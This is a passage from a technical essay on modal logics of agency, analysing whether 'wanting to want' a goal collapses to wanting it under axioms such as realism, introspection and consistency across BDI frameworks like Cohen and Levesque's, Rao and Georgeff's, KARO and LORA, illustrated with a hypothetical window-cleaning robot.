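Nesting can also occur inside a larger formula, as in GOAL(p ∨ GOAL q). The three premises also cover this case, because the first derivation proves axiom 4 for goals and line 3 of the second proves axiom 5. Together with K and D, these axioms make GOAL a KD45 operator, and *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* cites the result that every KD45 formula is equivalent to one without nesting. GOAL(p ∨ GOAL q) is equivalent to GOAL p ∨ GOAL q, because GOAL q is either true in all the selected worlds or false in all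 of them.

The proof concerns only the goals an agent has now. It does not apply to GOAL F GOAL φ, the goal of having φ as a goal at some time, because an agent may have no opinion about which goals it will have later.

### Which logics make these assumptions

Herzig and Lorini assume more than is needed to make wanting to want the same as wanting. Their axioms K, D, 4 and 5 for goals are enough without realism or introspection, by the same argument that showed stacked beliefs to be redundant. To separate the two in their system, one would have to give up axiom 4 or 5 as well as realism or introspection.

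According to Meyer and colleagues, Cohen and Levesque do not assume introspection of goals. Meyer and colleagues' version of the models requires only that the selected worlds be among the belief worlds (realism). Creel and colleagues add that at least one world must be selected (consistency), which gives axiom D. With realism and consistency but no introspection, neither GOAL φ nor GOAL GOAL φ implies the other in this logic.

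Cohen and Levesque's logic distinguishes GOAL GOAL φ from GOAL φ, but the two can differ only when the agent is unsure or mistaken about its goals. Suppose a robot has GOAL GOAL φ without GOAL φ. If it believed that it lacked the goal φ, realism would also give it the goal of lacking that goal, which would violate consistency. So it must think it possible that it already has the goal. The window-cleaning robot knows that the kitchen is not on its list, so GOAL GOAL cannot describe its wish.

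Another nested formula, GOAL BEL φ, does reduce to BEL φ in their logic. Belief obeys axioms 4 and 5, so an agent always has a correct opinion about what it currently believes, and realism and consistency then make the two formulas equivalent. Wanting to believe right now that the kitchen is clean is therefore the same as believing it. The revised definition of an achievement goal, ¬BEL φ ∧ GOAL F BEL φ, needs the operator F because, without F, the definition would contradict itself.

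That definition comes from Herzig and Longin's revision of Cohen and Levesque's theory. The original theory used a logic with quantifiers, and Herzig and Lorini object that some of its assumptions had no counterpart in the models. Herzig and Longin replaced it with a simpler propositional logic and gave a complete axiomatization, a list of axioms and rules from which every valid formula can be derived. Any proposed reduction of nested goals therefore has either a proof or a countermodel.

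The revised definition also causes a collapse. Herzig and Lorini derive AGOAL φ ↔ AGOAL BEL φ from it, so the achievement goal of a clean kitchen is the same as the achievement goal of believing that the kitchen is clean. Substituting BEL φ for φ in the definition gives ¬BEL BEL φ ∧ GOAL F BEL BEL φ, and since BEL BEL φ is equivalent to BEL φ, this reduces to the definition of AGOAL φ. Under the older definition, the two goals are not equivalent. At w4, the robot has the older kind of achievement goal for a clean kitchen, but not for believing that the kitchen is clean, because in w2 it never finds out.

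Herzig and Longin also weaken the definition of intention, because they consider both Cohen and Levesque's definition and a variant by Sadek and Bretier too strong. Under the variant, an agent must want to perform every action it believes would fulfil its intention. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who intends to spend a weekend in Paris during a train strike and might therefore be committed to stealing a car.

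### Whether an agent can be wrong about its goals

Meyer and colleagues call introspection of goals natural. They point out that people are aware of whether they intend to go to Paris. The assumption is most plausible for goals that an agent has just chosen by deliberating. It is also easy to build into a program that stores its goals in a list and answers questions about them by checking the list.

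Positive and negative introspection each rule out a different mistake. If the robot lacked a goal but believed it had that goal, negative introspection would also make it believe it lacked the goal, and its beliefs would conflict. If it had a goal but believed it didn't, positive introspection would cause a similar conflict. Both mistakes seem possible for a machine that stores its beliefs about its goals separately from the goals themselves. This could happen if a technician added or removed a goal overnight and the robot kept relying on yesterday's copy of its goal list. The kitchen model can represent both kinds of edit if the goal arrows from w4, where the robot actually is, differ from those in the worlds it thinks possible.

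| What happened overnight | Goal arrows from w4 | Goal arrows from w1, w2 and w3 | GOAL F p at w4 | GOAL GOAL F p at w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | w1, w2 | w1, w2 | true | true |
| the technician deleted the kitchen goal | w1, w2, w3 | w1, w2 | false | true |
| the technician added the kitchen goal | w1, w2 | w1, w2, w3 | true | false |

Realism and consistency hold in all three cases. After the deletion, negative introspection fails, and so does the inference from GOAL GOAL F p to GOAL F p. The robot wrongly believes that it has a goal and, by realism, what it believes holds in every future it selects, even though it has not set out to acquire a goal. After the addition, positive introspection fails, and the robot has a goal without having the goal of having it.

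A defender of introspection could reply that the robot's real goals are whatever it consults when it acts, so if it plans from yesterday's copy, that copy is its goal list. This reply works if the robot keeps only one list, but not if its planner reads the new list while the part of the program that answers questions about its goals still reads the old one.

Introspection is also demanding for an agent that never makes such mistakes. By axiom K, every logical consequence of the agent's goals is also a goal, and positive introspection requires the agent to believe that it has each of these goals. Negative introspection requires a belief about every goal it lacks, including goals it has never considered. These requirements are tolerable in a specification of an ideal reasoner, but no program can store all those beliefs explicitly.

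Meyer and colleagues also claim that the two axioms yield introspection for persistent goals and intentions. This seems too strong for the definitions in their chapter, where a goal's persistence depends on how long the agent actually keeps it. A robot may keep its goal to the end even though it believes this morning that it might give up at noon. The axioms therefore allow it to have a persistent goal without believing that it has one. Herzig and Lorini avoid this problem in their final definition, which treats an intention as an achievement goal together with the belief that nobody else will bring the result about. An agent with introspection knows whether it meets both conditions.

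A different problem arises for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences, such as "if the robot believes this sentence, then φ". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that for such agents, axioms K and 4 and the rule that an agent believes every theorem are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Here, the theorem means that an agent that believes "if I believe φ, then φ" also believes φ. Now let φ be a contradiction. By axiom D, the agent never believes φ, so "if I believe φ, then φ" is a theorem and the agent believes it. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes φ, which violates axiom D.

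The paper's result is about belief, but the argument depends only on the axioms, which GOAL also satisfies once the collapse holds. The argument would therefore also apply to GOAL in a language with self-referring sentences about goals. Herzig and Lorini's propositional language has none, so the result doesn't affect their system. A designer who wanted to add such sentences would have to give up one of the axioms.

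### Whether an agent should select what it believes inevitable

Realism is hard to fault if GOAL describes the features of the futures an agent has selected. Every future the robot thinks possible includes everything it thinks inevitable, so if it selected futures without the rain, it would be planning for futures it does not expect.

Realism is much less convincing as a principle about wanting, and Meyer and colleagues describe it as "somewhat counterintuitive". *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) repeats Thomason's example of someone who thinks that it is going to rain and that the rain will make him wet. He should conclude that he will get wet, although he would not like to. Herzig and Lorini also present Paglieri and Castelfranchi's account of how desires turn into intentions, in which an agent assesses whether a desire is impossible and whether it will come true by itself.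 If the desire will come true by itself, the agent presumably has nothing to pursue, yet under realism it still has a goal.

The proof of the collapse applies realism to the agent's own present goals. Nothing the window-cleaning robot does can make it true that the kitchen is already on its list, so it makes some sense to treat the omission as a fixed fact, like the rain. But that omission is what the robot objects to. One could restrict realism to statements that do not mention the agent's goals. The robot would then select worlds that match the ones it thinks possible in everything except its goals and its beliefs about them, and it could aim to have the kitchen on its list while knowing that it does not. However, it would then be selecting worlds that it believes are not actual, which realism was meant to prevent.

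Sadek's condition, that at least one selected world is also a belief world, undoes only half of the collapse. It implies BEL φ → ¬GOAL ¬φ. A robot that lacks the goal φ believes that it lacks it, so the condition gives ¬GOAL GOAL φ, and the window-cleaning robot is still impossible. A robot that has the goal φ also believes that it has it, but this implies only ¬GOAL ¬GOAL φ, which means that the robot does not aim to lack the goal.

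Adding a world w5 to the model shows that GOAL GOAL φ need not follow. In w5, which the robot rules out, a technician has deleted the robot's kitchen goal and the owner mops anyway. If the robot selects w1 and w5, GOAL F p is true because the kitchen becomes clean in both, but GOAL GOAL F p is false because the robot does not have the goal in w5. Sadek's condition therefore allows a robot to want a clean kitchen and have no aims concerning its own goals.

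Without any form of realism, the other half fails too. The worlds the window-cleaning robot selects may all be ones it believes are not actual. Suppose the kitchen is on its list in all of these worlds, but gets clean in only some of them. Then GOAL GOAL F p is true and GOAL F p is false, even though the robot's beliefs about its own goals are correct. Rao and Georgeff's strong realism does not imply that an agent has its beliefs as goals either, so line 3 of each derivation cannot be used in their system.

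### Whether goals must be consistent

Consistency (axiom D) is the least controversial premise when GOAL stands for choice, because an agent cannot act on two incompatible choices. GOAL GOAL φ also still implies GOAL φ without D, as long as goals obey axiom K. Suppose a robot had both GOAL GOAL φ and GOAL ¬GOAL φ. By K, it would have a contradiction as a goal, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it would have every goal, including φ.

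Wanting to want can differ from wanting if an agent's goals can conflict without giving it every other goal. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* defines a goal operator that allows this. An agent may have φ and ¬φ as separate goals, but they never combine into a contradictory goal because the operator does not obey K. In a logic that had such an operator and also allowed nesting, the window-cleaning robot could have the goal of having the kitchen on its list and, because of realism, the goal of not having it there, and neither would give it the goal of a clean kitchen.

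### Choice and desire

The best defence of the collapse is that GOAL stands for a settled choice. Once the robot has chosen a clean kitchen, that choice is part of its present situation, and every future it has selected starts from that situation. Saying it has also chosen to have made this choice adds nothing. If it has not chosen a clean kitchen, every future it has selected starts without that choice. On this reading, GOAL GOAL φ means the same as GOAL φ, much as "I have decided that I have decided to go" just reports a decision to go. The defence seems right to me only for choices that are present and known to the agent, which are the ones realism and introspection describe.

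Desire satisfies none of the premises. People can have desires without knowing it, and they do not desire everything they expect, as Thomason's example shows. Their desires also conflict. Herzig and Lorini mention a man who wants to marry Ann and wants to marry Beth. *BDI logics for BDI architectures* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2017) describes desires as "fundamentally paraconsistent", meaning that contradictory desires do not lead to a desire for everything. The argument that the collapse still holds without D therefore fails for desire. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) accordingly treats desire and choice separately, adding choice to a logic of belief, desire and preference.

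If the premises held for desire, everyone who lacked a desire would want to lack it. Frankfurt's physician would want to lack the craving he is trying to acquire, and Lee's nineteen-year-old, who wishes he had sexual desires, would wish he had none.

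## Logics in which nested goals cannot be removed

Under axioms K and D alone, wanting to want something is not equivalent to wanting it, as a model with three worlds shows. One goal arrow runs from w to v, one from v to u, and one from u to itself. Every world has an outgoing arrow, as D requires, and K holds in every model.

The only goal arrow from w leads to v, so GOAL p is true at w exactly when p is true at v. Evaluating GOAL GOAL p at w means following two arrows, from w to v and then to u, so it is true at w exactly when p is true at u. The truth of p at v doesn't affect its truth at u, so all four combinations of truth values for GOAL p and GOAL GOAL p are possible at w. In the table, p stands for any statement, and the last column uses "the kitchen gets clean" as an example.

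| p at v | p at u | GOAL p at w | GOAL GOAL p at w | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | false | the robot wants a clean kitchen without wanting to want one |
| false | true | false | true | the window-cleaning robot, which wants a goal it lacks |
| true | true | true | true | the robot wants both |
| false | false | false | false | the robot wants neither |

In a longer chain, whether a formula with n GOALs in front of p is true depends only on whether p is true at the world n steps along. So no two strings of GOALs of different lengths are equivalent.

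The chain lacks two arrows that would make GOAL p and GOAL GOAL p equivalent. GOAL p → GOAL GOAL p is axiom 4, which requires an arrow from w to u. The converse requires a two-step route wherever there is a direct arrow. The chain has no such route from w to v, but an arrow from v to itself would create one. A designer can add either arrow without the other, so the two implications are independent.

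As with the failure of realism in the previous section, the formulas differ in truth value even if the robot has correct beliefs about its own goals, because nothing here links beliefs to goals. Most agent logics include such a link, which can remove some of the differences.

### Intentions about intentions in Rao and Georgeff's logic

Rao and Georgeff let an agent intend anything the language can express, including that it have a certain intention, goal or belief. They admit that some people would count only intentions to act as real intentions. In their logic, only intentions to act produce behaviour. Under axiom AI3, an agent that intends to perform a single primitive action next performs it, successfully or not. No axiom makes an agent that intends to have a goal take any step toward having that goal.

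Four other axioms bear on nesting.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AI1 | GOAL α → BEL α, if α is an O-formula | the agent believes its goals are attainable |
| AI4 | INTEND φ → BEL INTEND φ | the agent believes it has the intentions it has |
| AI5 | GOAL φ → BEL GOAL φ | the agent believes it has the goals it has |
| AI6 | INTEND φ → GOAL INTEND φ | the agent has the goal of having the intentions it has |

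AI1, the axiom for strong realism, applies to O-formulas, which do not claim that something holds on every branch of the future. "Optionally, the kitchen gets clean" is an O-formula, but "inevitably, the kitchen gets clean" is not. Formally, an O-formula has no positive occurrences of "inevitable" and no negative occurrences of "optional" outside BEL, GOAL and INTEND. INTEND φ and GOAL φ are therefore O-formulas for any φ.

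Substituting INTEND φ for α in AI1 gives GOAL INTEND φ → BEL INTEND φ, a consequence that Rao and Georgeff do not draw. A robot that has the goal of being committed to a clean kitchen therefore already believes that it is committed. This follows because a sub-world is made by removing branches from a tree, which changes what can still happen but must leave the belief, goal and intention arrows the same. Every belief world contains a goal world as a sub-world, so if the robot intends φ in all its goal worlds, it also intends φ in all its belief worlds.

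A present-tense wish to intend something can thus go unmet only if the agent wrongly believes that it already has the intention. Such mistakes are possible because under AI4 an intention implies the belief that one has it, but the belief does not imply the intention. A robot that knows it lacks the intention cannot wish for it. By the same reasoning, GOAL GOAL φ implies BEL GOAL φ, so the window-cleaning robot, which knows what is on its list, is impossible here too. So is the robot that wants a clean kitchen but has the goal of not wanting one, because it would believe both that it does not want a clean kitchen (by AI1) and that it does (by AI5).

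The same applies to intentions to intend, because axiom AI2 makes any O-formula that the agent intends a goal as well. In Rao and Georgeff's example of a nested intention, an agent intends that it will inevitably, at some point, intend to do e. It follows that the agent believes there is a branch on which it comes to intend e, but not that it believes it already intends e.

AI6 works in the other direction. If an agent intends something, it also has the goal of intending it. Meyer and colleagues take this to mean that intentions "are really wished for". That is a strong assumption if GOAL covers anything like Frankfurt's desires. The unwilling addict who sets out to buy the drug intends to buy it, so under AI6 he also has the goal of having that intention. The axiom is easier to accept if GOAL stands for what the agent has settled on, whether or not it likes the result.

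### What happens when the implications become equivalences

Rao and Georgeff remark that one could strengthen AI4, AI5 and AI6 by turning each implication into an equivalence. INTEND φ would then be equivalent to both BEL INTEND φ and GOAL INTEND φ, and GOAL φ would be equivalent to BEL GOAL φ. They note that this would collapse "mixed, nested modalities", meaning formulas with one kind of attitude inside another.

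Under the stronger axioms, a robot that has the goal of being committed to a clean kitchen also has that commitment. The equivalence in AI6 states this directly, but it already follows from AI1 and the stronger AI4. If φ is an O-formula, φ is then also a goal, by AI2. This resembles Frankfurt's claim that a second-order volition presupposes the desire it is about, but here the result follows from assumptions about what agents believe.

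GOAL GOAL φ is not a mixed nesting, and the remark does not cover it. One direction is provable:

1. GOAL GOAL φ (assumption)
2. BEL GOAL φ (from 1, by AI1)
3. GOAL φ (from 2, by the stronger AI5)

An attempt to prove the converse, GOAL φ → GOAL GOAL φ, gets only as far as BEL GOAL φ, because no axiom lets us derive GOAL GOAL φ from that belief. Showing that no other proof exists requires a countermodel, which is a model where all the axioms hold, GOAL φ is true and GOAL GOAL φ is false.

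The test has to leave out AI8, the axiom that the agent eventually drops every intention. As written, AI8 contradicts the rule that agents intend every logical truth, because the robot would eventually have to stop intending that the kitchen be clean or not clean. Including AI8 would therefore make anything provable. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting the axiom to action formulas so that agents can keep their maintenance goals, and a limit to single actions would also remove the contradiction. The conditions on arrows that they print beside AI4 to AI6 do not match those axioms, so a countermodel has to satisfy the axioms themselves.

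Let C stand for "the kitchen inevitably becomes clean". The robot is in b and knows it.

| World | What happens | Belief arrows to | Goal arrows to | GOAL C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | two branches: the robot mops and the kitchen becomes clean, or it stays in the hall and the kitchen stays dirty | b | g1, g2 | true |
| g1 | b without the branch on which the kitchen stays dirty | b | g1, g2 | true |
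| g2 | the owner mops and the kitchen becomes clean, and the robot does not care | g2 | g2, n | false |
| n | nobody mops and the kitchen stays dirty | n | n | false |

The kitchen inevitably becomes clean in g1 and g2, so GOAL C is true at b. But GOAL C is false at g2, because one of the robot's goal worlds there is n. GOAL GOAL C is therefore false at b, so the converse fails.

The axioms hold. Strong realism is satisfied because b contains g1, and g2 and n each count as a part of themselves. The stronger AI5 holds because the robot's goals in each world match its goals in the one world it thinks possible there. Let the intention arrows from all four worlds lead to g1, g2 and n. The robot then has the same intentions everywhere, so the stronger AI4 and AI6 hold, and AI2 holds because every goal world is also an intention world. Something different happens next in each of the three worlds,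 so the robot intends no particular action, which satisfies AI3. At later moments, all arrows from b and g1 can lead to b, and each arrow from g2 or n can lead back to the world it starts from.

The strengthened logic therefore allows a robot that wants a clean kitchen and has no aims about its own goals, but not a robot that wants to have a goal it lacks. Sadek's weaker condition, combined with introspection, had the same effect.

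Even this half depends on g2, a world that the robot has selected as a goal although it believes g2 is not actual and could not become actual. If every goal world had to be part of some belief world, the full collapse would return. When the robot has the goal φ, AI5 implies that it has that goal in all its belief worlds. The parts of a belief world have the same goal arrows as the belief world itself, so the robot would also have the goal φ in all its goal worlds, which gives GOAL GOAL φ. Anyone who rejects goal worlds like g2 as implausible therefore has to accept the full collapse.

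### Goals about other agents' goals

When the robot asks its owner to mop, it expresses the goal that the owner have a goal. If GOALᵣ stands for the robot's goals and GOALₒ for the owner's, the robot's attitude is GOALᵣ GOALₒ φ, where φ is "the kitchen gets clean". This goal is nested but not second-order.

Introspection does not remove the nesting when the robot has a goal about the owner's goals, because it gives neither agent access to the other's goals. The proof that nested goals collapse requires the robot to have correct beliefs about the inner goal, and no axiom guarantees this when the inner goal is the owner's.

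A model with four worlds shows that the nesting cannot be removed even when both agents satisfy realism, introspection and consistency. The worlds differ in whether the owner wants the kitchen clean and in whether it gets clean. The owner always knows what she wants but not what will happen. In worlds where she wants a clean kitchen, she selects the world in which she wants it and gets it. In worlds where she does not, she selects both of the worlds she thinks possible. The robot cannot rule out any of the four worlds.

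If the robot selects the two worlds in which the owner wants a clean kitchen, GOALᵣ GOALₒ φ is true, but GOALᵣ φ is false because the kitchen stays dirty in one of them. GOALₒ φ may also be false, since the owner may not want a clean kitchen. If the robot instead selects the two worlds in which the kitchen gets clean, it has the goal φ without a goal about what the owner wants. Only adjacent operators for the same agent merge in this model, so GOALᵣ GOALᵣ GOALₒ φ reduces to GOALᵣ GOALₒ φ but no further.

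Realism still limits what the robot can want of the owner. If it *knows* that she does not want to mop, then she does not want to in any of the worlds it selects, so it cannot have the goal that she want to now. This is the situation in which people usually make requests. A request is therefore better described with a time operator, F, as the goal that the hearer come to have the goal, GOALᵣ F GOALₒ φ. The version without F fits a robot that hopes its owner already plans to mop.

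Requests also affect what counts as an intention. Cohen and Levesque require an agent to expect to succeed through its own action. A robot that can only ask its owner to clean the kitchen does not meet this condition, because asking does not clean the kitchen. Sadek and Bretier relax the definition so that the agent's action need only lead to a later action by someone else. The robot can then intend the kitchen to be clean even if its whole plan is to get the owner to want it clean.

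Other agents' attitudes also matter outside conversation. Andrew (2002), reviewing Michael Wooldridge's *Reasoning about Rational Agents*, mentions a share-trading agent that has to guess what other traders intend. Such an agent needs beliefs about other traders' intentions, and if it tries to influence the market, it also needs goals about those intentions. A logic that could not nest attitudes would be of little use for modelling it.

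### Desires in LORA and KARO

Wooldridge's 2000 book sets out the Logic of Rational Agents, or LORA. Like Rao and Georgeff's logic, it has branching time and separate operators for belief, desire and intention. Desires and intentions in LORA obey K and D, so the chain from w to v to u separates desiring to desire from desiring. Wooldridge then examines possible links between the attitudes one at a time and doubts several.

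Among other links, Wooldridge doubts that an agent believes whatever it desires. According to *Notes taken from 'Reasoning About Rational Agents' (2000), by Michael Wooldridge* (2007), a reader's summary, his counterexample is someone who desires to be rich but clearly should not conclude that he is. The example also counts against AI1. "I am rich" is an O-formula because it makes no claim about the branches of the future, so under AI1 anyone who has the present-tense goal of being rich believes that he is rich. Without AI1, the window-cleaning robot can want the kitchen on its list while knowing that it is not there.

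Wooldridge is more sympathetic to a weaker link, that an agent does not desire what it believes to be false. He thinks this makes sense if present-directed and future-directed desires are kept apart. A person who knows that he is poor can desire to be rich later, but someone who believes that it is raining has no use for the desire that it not be raining now, since he cannot change what is already the case. As under Sadek's condition, introspection then rules out a window-cleaning robot that desires that the kitchen be on its list now. The robot would have to desire that the kitchen be on its list *later*. That describes what the robot wants reasonably well, but it seems less apt for Lee's nineteen-year-old, who is unhappy about the desires he has now.

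KARO, a framework whose name stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities, describes agents through the actions they can perform. Meyer and colleagues give it a desire operator, DES, and place no conditions on its accessibility relation. DES therefore satisfies axiom K but not axiom D, and desires about desires never reduce to simpler ones. Goals are more complicated because KARO defines φ as a goal if φ is false, the agent desires φ, and some sequence of actions available to the agent would make φ true.

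KARO treats goals as things still to be achieved, and this applies to second-order goals too. An agent can have the goal of having the goal p only if p is not already its goal. A robot therefore cannot aim at a clean kitchen and also aim at being a robot with that goal, and the window-cleaning robot is the normal case.

The robot must also desire that p be a goal. By definition p is a goal only when the kitchen is not clean, so by K the robot desires that the kitchen not be clean. If it also desired a clean kitchen, it would desire a contradiction and hence everything. A robot with consistent desires must therefore start without the desire for a clean kitchen, and it can achieve its second-order goal only through an action that gives it that desire. KARO's special actions for changing an agent's mind revise its beliefs and add or remove commitments, but none changes its desires. An ordinary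 action could, because actions in KARO may change the agent's state of mind as well as the world.

In KARO, agents commit to actions, but the framework forbids nesting the actions of committing and uncommitting. Schmidt and Tishkovsky's *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes* presents a related logic that allows this nesting but removes it by axiom. Being committed to committing to an action is equivalent to being committed to the action, and being committed to uncommitting from it is equivalent to not being committed to it. A robot that has never thought about the neighbour's garage is therefore committed to uncommitting from cleaning it. Wishes in this logic obey only K, so they keep their nesting. This difference makes some sense, since someone who has promised to promise has arguably already made the promise, while someone who wishes for a wish may not have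 it.

### Desires as entries in a list

The logics above start from worlds and arrows. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each agent a belief base, a list of formulas it explicitly believes, and computes the arrows from that list. An agent desires α if its list contains a formula of the form α → good, where "good" means that the agent gets a reward. Desires are thus beliefs about what is rewarding, a view the paper connects with the "desire-as-belief" thesis in philosophy.

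Entries can mention what is on a list. If LIST α means that α is on the robot's own list, the robot can have either of these entries:

- e1: p → good, the desire for a clean kitchen
- e2: LIST(e1) → good, the desire to have that desire

These are two different formulas, so the robot can have either one without the other. An entry can also refer to another agent's list, so the robot can desire that its owner desire something.

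The framework also has an operator for attraction, written ATT here. A state is attractive to the robot if it satisfies at least one of the robot's desires, and ATT φ is true if every state in which φ holds is attractive. GOAL φ has the reverse condition, requiring φ to hold in every selected world. Because ATT φ covers every φ-state, a robot attracted to a clean kitchen is also attracted to a clean kitchen in a burning house, which limits how well ATT describes a goal.

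If e1 and e2 are the only entries that could ever be on the robot's list, ATT separates all four cases.

| On the robot's list | ATT p | ATT ATT p |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | false | false |
| e1 | true | false |
| e2 | false | true |
| e1 and e2 | true | true |

With only e2 on its list, the robot is attracted to every state in which e1 is on its list. Those are exactly the states in which it is attracted to a clean kitchen, but only because the vocabulary is restricted. If the robot could also have the entry "(clean or tidy) → good", it could be attracted to a clean kitchen without e1, and e2 would not make that state attractive. e2 expresses a desire for one particular entry, and other entries with the same effect do not satisfy it. This may be just what the window-cleaning robot wants, since its owner reads the lists.

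De Lima and colleagues do not assume that agents have correct beliefs about their own beliefs, but they show how to add the assumption. The robot then considers possible only those states in which its list is what it actually is. This does not affect ATT ATT p, because ATT also covers states that the robot rules out. It does affect the framework's operator for "realistic" attraction, which covers only states the robot thinks possible. If e1 is not on its list, an introspective robot thinks no state possible in which e1 is on the list. The robot is then realistically attracted to having e1 on its list, because there are no such states to count against the attraction, and it is realistically repelled by having e1 on its list for the same reason. Introspection therefore causes this problem only for attitudes that depend only on the states the agent thinks possible.

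### What it costs to keep the nesting

A logic can keep nested goals and still be decidable, but it can be harder to determine whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, true at some world of some model. For a single operator with axioms K, D, 4 and 5, this problem is NP-complete, and every satisfiable formula has a small model, because nesting never leads to new worlds. With K and D alone, each further GOAL can lead to new worlds, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, although they can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. With two or more agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with all four axioms, because goals about another agent's goals cannot be removed.

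Other features of agent logics cause more difficulty than nested goals. Schmidt and Tishkovsky prove that their logic is decidable and that checking satisfiability takes at least exponential and at most doubly exponential time. The lower bound comes from the logic of actions that their logic contains, and would be the same without wishes. They describe the decision procedure that follows from their proof as too slow for practical use. They also leave open what happens when one adds axioms that link attitudes, such as an axiom that agents always know their commitments. Introspection and realism are links of this kind, so their result does not settle how much complexity these would add. LORA has no complete axiomatization, and Andrew sees little hope of one, but he attributes this to the number of specialized logics that it combines.

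A designer who already has a model of the robot has the easier task of checking whether a given formula is true in it. *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) studies this problem for logics like Rao and Georgeff's, with attitudes nested to any depth. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the underlying logic of time, CTL\*, without any attitudes. The paper's method builds a graph of the possible situations and labels each one with the subformulas true there, starting with the shortest. To check GOAL GOAL p, it first marks the situations in which GOAL p holds and then follows the goal arrows once more. With CTL, a simpler logic of time, the running time is polynomial in the length of the formula, including any extra GOALs, but exponential in the number of possible worlds, because the graph has to track the state of every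 world at once.

De Lima and colleagues give an algorithm that works from the agents' lists rather than a list of worlds. It needs only polynomial memory, including for formulas that nest one attitude inside another. By contrast, they calculate that a model made of worlds and arrows would need 5.5 × 10²³ states for the card game Hanabi, with four players holding five cards each from a deck of fifty.

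## Wanting to adopt a goal one does not yet have

The kitchen is not on the window-cleaning robot's list now, but the robot aims to have it there later. An achievement goal (AGOAL) describes this better than the plain operator GOAL, because an agent has an achievement goal only while there is something left to achieve. If the goal the robot wants to adopt is also an achievement goal, the formula is AGOAL AGOAL p.

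In Herzig and Lorini's logic, GOAL GOAL p is equivalent to GOAL p, but AGOAL AGOAL p is incompatible with AGOAL p.

### Nested achievement goals

Herzig and Lorini do not discuss nested achievement goals, but their definition, AGOAL φ = ¬BEL φ ∧ GOAL F BEL φ, determines what the formula means:

1. AGOAL AGOAL p ↔ ¬BEL AGOAL p ∧ GOAL F BEL AGOAL p (definition)
2. BEL AGOAL p ↔ AGOAL p (introspection and axiom D for belief)
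3. AGOAL AGOAL p ↔ ¬AGOAL p ∧ GOAL F AGOAL p (from 1 and 2)

Line 2 uses two principles listed as derivable: an agent that has an achievement goal believes that it does, and an agent that lacks one believes that it does not. As with plain goals, axiom D then rules out mistakenly believing that one has the goal. Line 3 replaces BEL AGOAL p with AGOAL p inside GOAL F as well. This step is allowed only because line 2 is a theorem and so holds at every moment of every world. The robot therefore has to be right about its goals in the future too.

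According to line 3, a robot wants to adopt the goal of a clean kitchen if it lacks that goal now and has it at some point in every future it selects. A robot therefore cannot have both AGOAL p and AGOAL AGOAL p. KARO's definition of a goal also rules out this combination, for a similar reason.

The derivation is shorter for Cohen and Levesque's definition, AGOAL φ = GOAL F φ ∧ BEL ¬φ:

1. AGOAL AGOAL p ↔ GOAL F AGOAL p ∧ BEL ¬AGOAL p (definition)
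2. BEL ¬AGOAL p ↔ ¬AGOAL p (introspection and axiom D for belief)
3. AGOAL AGOAL p ↔ GOAL F AGOAL p ∧ ¬AGOAL p (from 1 and 2)

Only line 2 uses introspection, and positive introspection is enough to make the two goals incompatible. A robot with the goal AGOAL p would believe that it had this goal, so it could not also believe that it lacked it. But Cohen and Levesque do not assume introspection of goals. In the master's thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) writes that an agent will "obviously be competent" about its achievement goals, meaning that its beliefs about them are true, but none of the axioms that Creel lists for the theory guarantees this. A robot that relies on an outdated copy of its goal list can have the goal, believe that it lacks it, and aim to acquire it.

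### How goals survive events

The formula GOAL F AGOAL p is about goals the robot will have later, so its consequences depend on how goals change. Cohen and Levesque's original theory has no principles connecting events with changes in belief. Herzig and Lorini add a rule for belief and a parallel one for choice. Under the choice rule, when an event happens, the agent discards every selected world in which that event does not happen next and moves the remaining worlds forward one step. In symbols, if event a leads from w to w′, then C(w′) = Rₐ(C(w)), where C(w) is the set of worlds selected at w and Rₐ moves a world past the event.

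This equation combines two principles. Let [a] φ mean "if a happens next, φ holds afterwards".

- *No forgetting:* if the agent has the goal [a] φ, and a happens in at least one selected world, then after a it has the goal φ.
- *No learning:* if a happens and the agent then has the goal φ, it already had the goal [a] φ.

Herzig and Lorini write out both principles for belief. For choice, they write out only the first and put an ellipsis in place of the second, but the equation implies both.

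The no-forgetting principle explains why achievement goals persist. Suppose the robot has the achievement goal of a clean kitchen and the doorbell rings, which happens in some of the futures the robot has selected.

1. In every selected world, the robot comes to believe p at some moment.
2. That moment is not the present. The robot does not believe p now, and by introspection and realism it does not believe p now in any selected world either.
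3. So in every selected world where the doorbell rings next, the robot comes to believe p after the ring.
4. After the ring, these are the only worlds left, so GOAL F BEL p still holds.
5. Either the robot now believes p and has achieved its goal, or it does not believe p and still has the goal.

The argument does not cover surprises, which are events that happen in none of the robot's selected worlds. After a surprise, the robot must revise its beliefs if it had thought the event impossible, but only its goals if it had thought the event possible. The robot's own actions are never surprises, because Herzig and Lorini assume that an agent performs an action only if it performs that action in all its selected worlds.

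Meyer and colleagues' theorem needs no unspecified condition under which an agent may drop a goal, which they consider an advantage over Cohen and Levesque. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* also criticizes Cohen and Levesque's theory for leaving these "other reasons" for dropping a goal unanalysed. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home at night without a key and plans to climb over the wall, but no longer needs to climb once another student arrives and opens the door.

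In Herzig and Lorini's account, the outcome depends on which futures the first student had selected. If the other student's arrival occurs in none of them, it is a surprise, and the first student revises his goals by a rule that the theory does not supply. If it occurs in one of them, he keeps the goal of being over the wall and climbs it even though there is an open door beside it. The account therefore still relies on an unspecified condition, with surprises now filling that role.

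Unsurprising events can also give the robot new goals. Suppose it has selected two futures. In one, its owner asks it to clean the kitchen, and it mops and sees that the kitchen is clean. In the other, she does not ask, and it spends the day charging while the kitchen stays dirty. The robot does not yet have the achievement goal of a clean kitchen, because it never sees one in the second future. If she asks, only the first future remains, so the robot has the goal.

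### The limit on wanting a new goal

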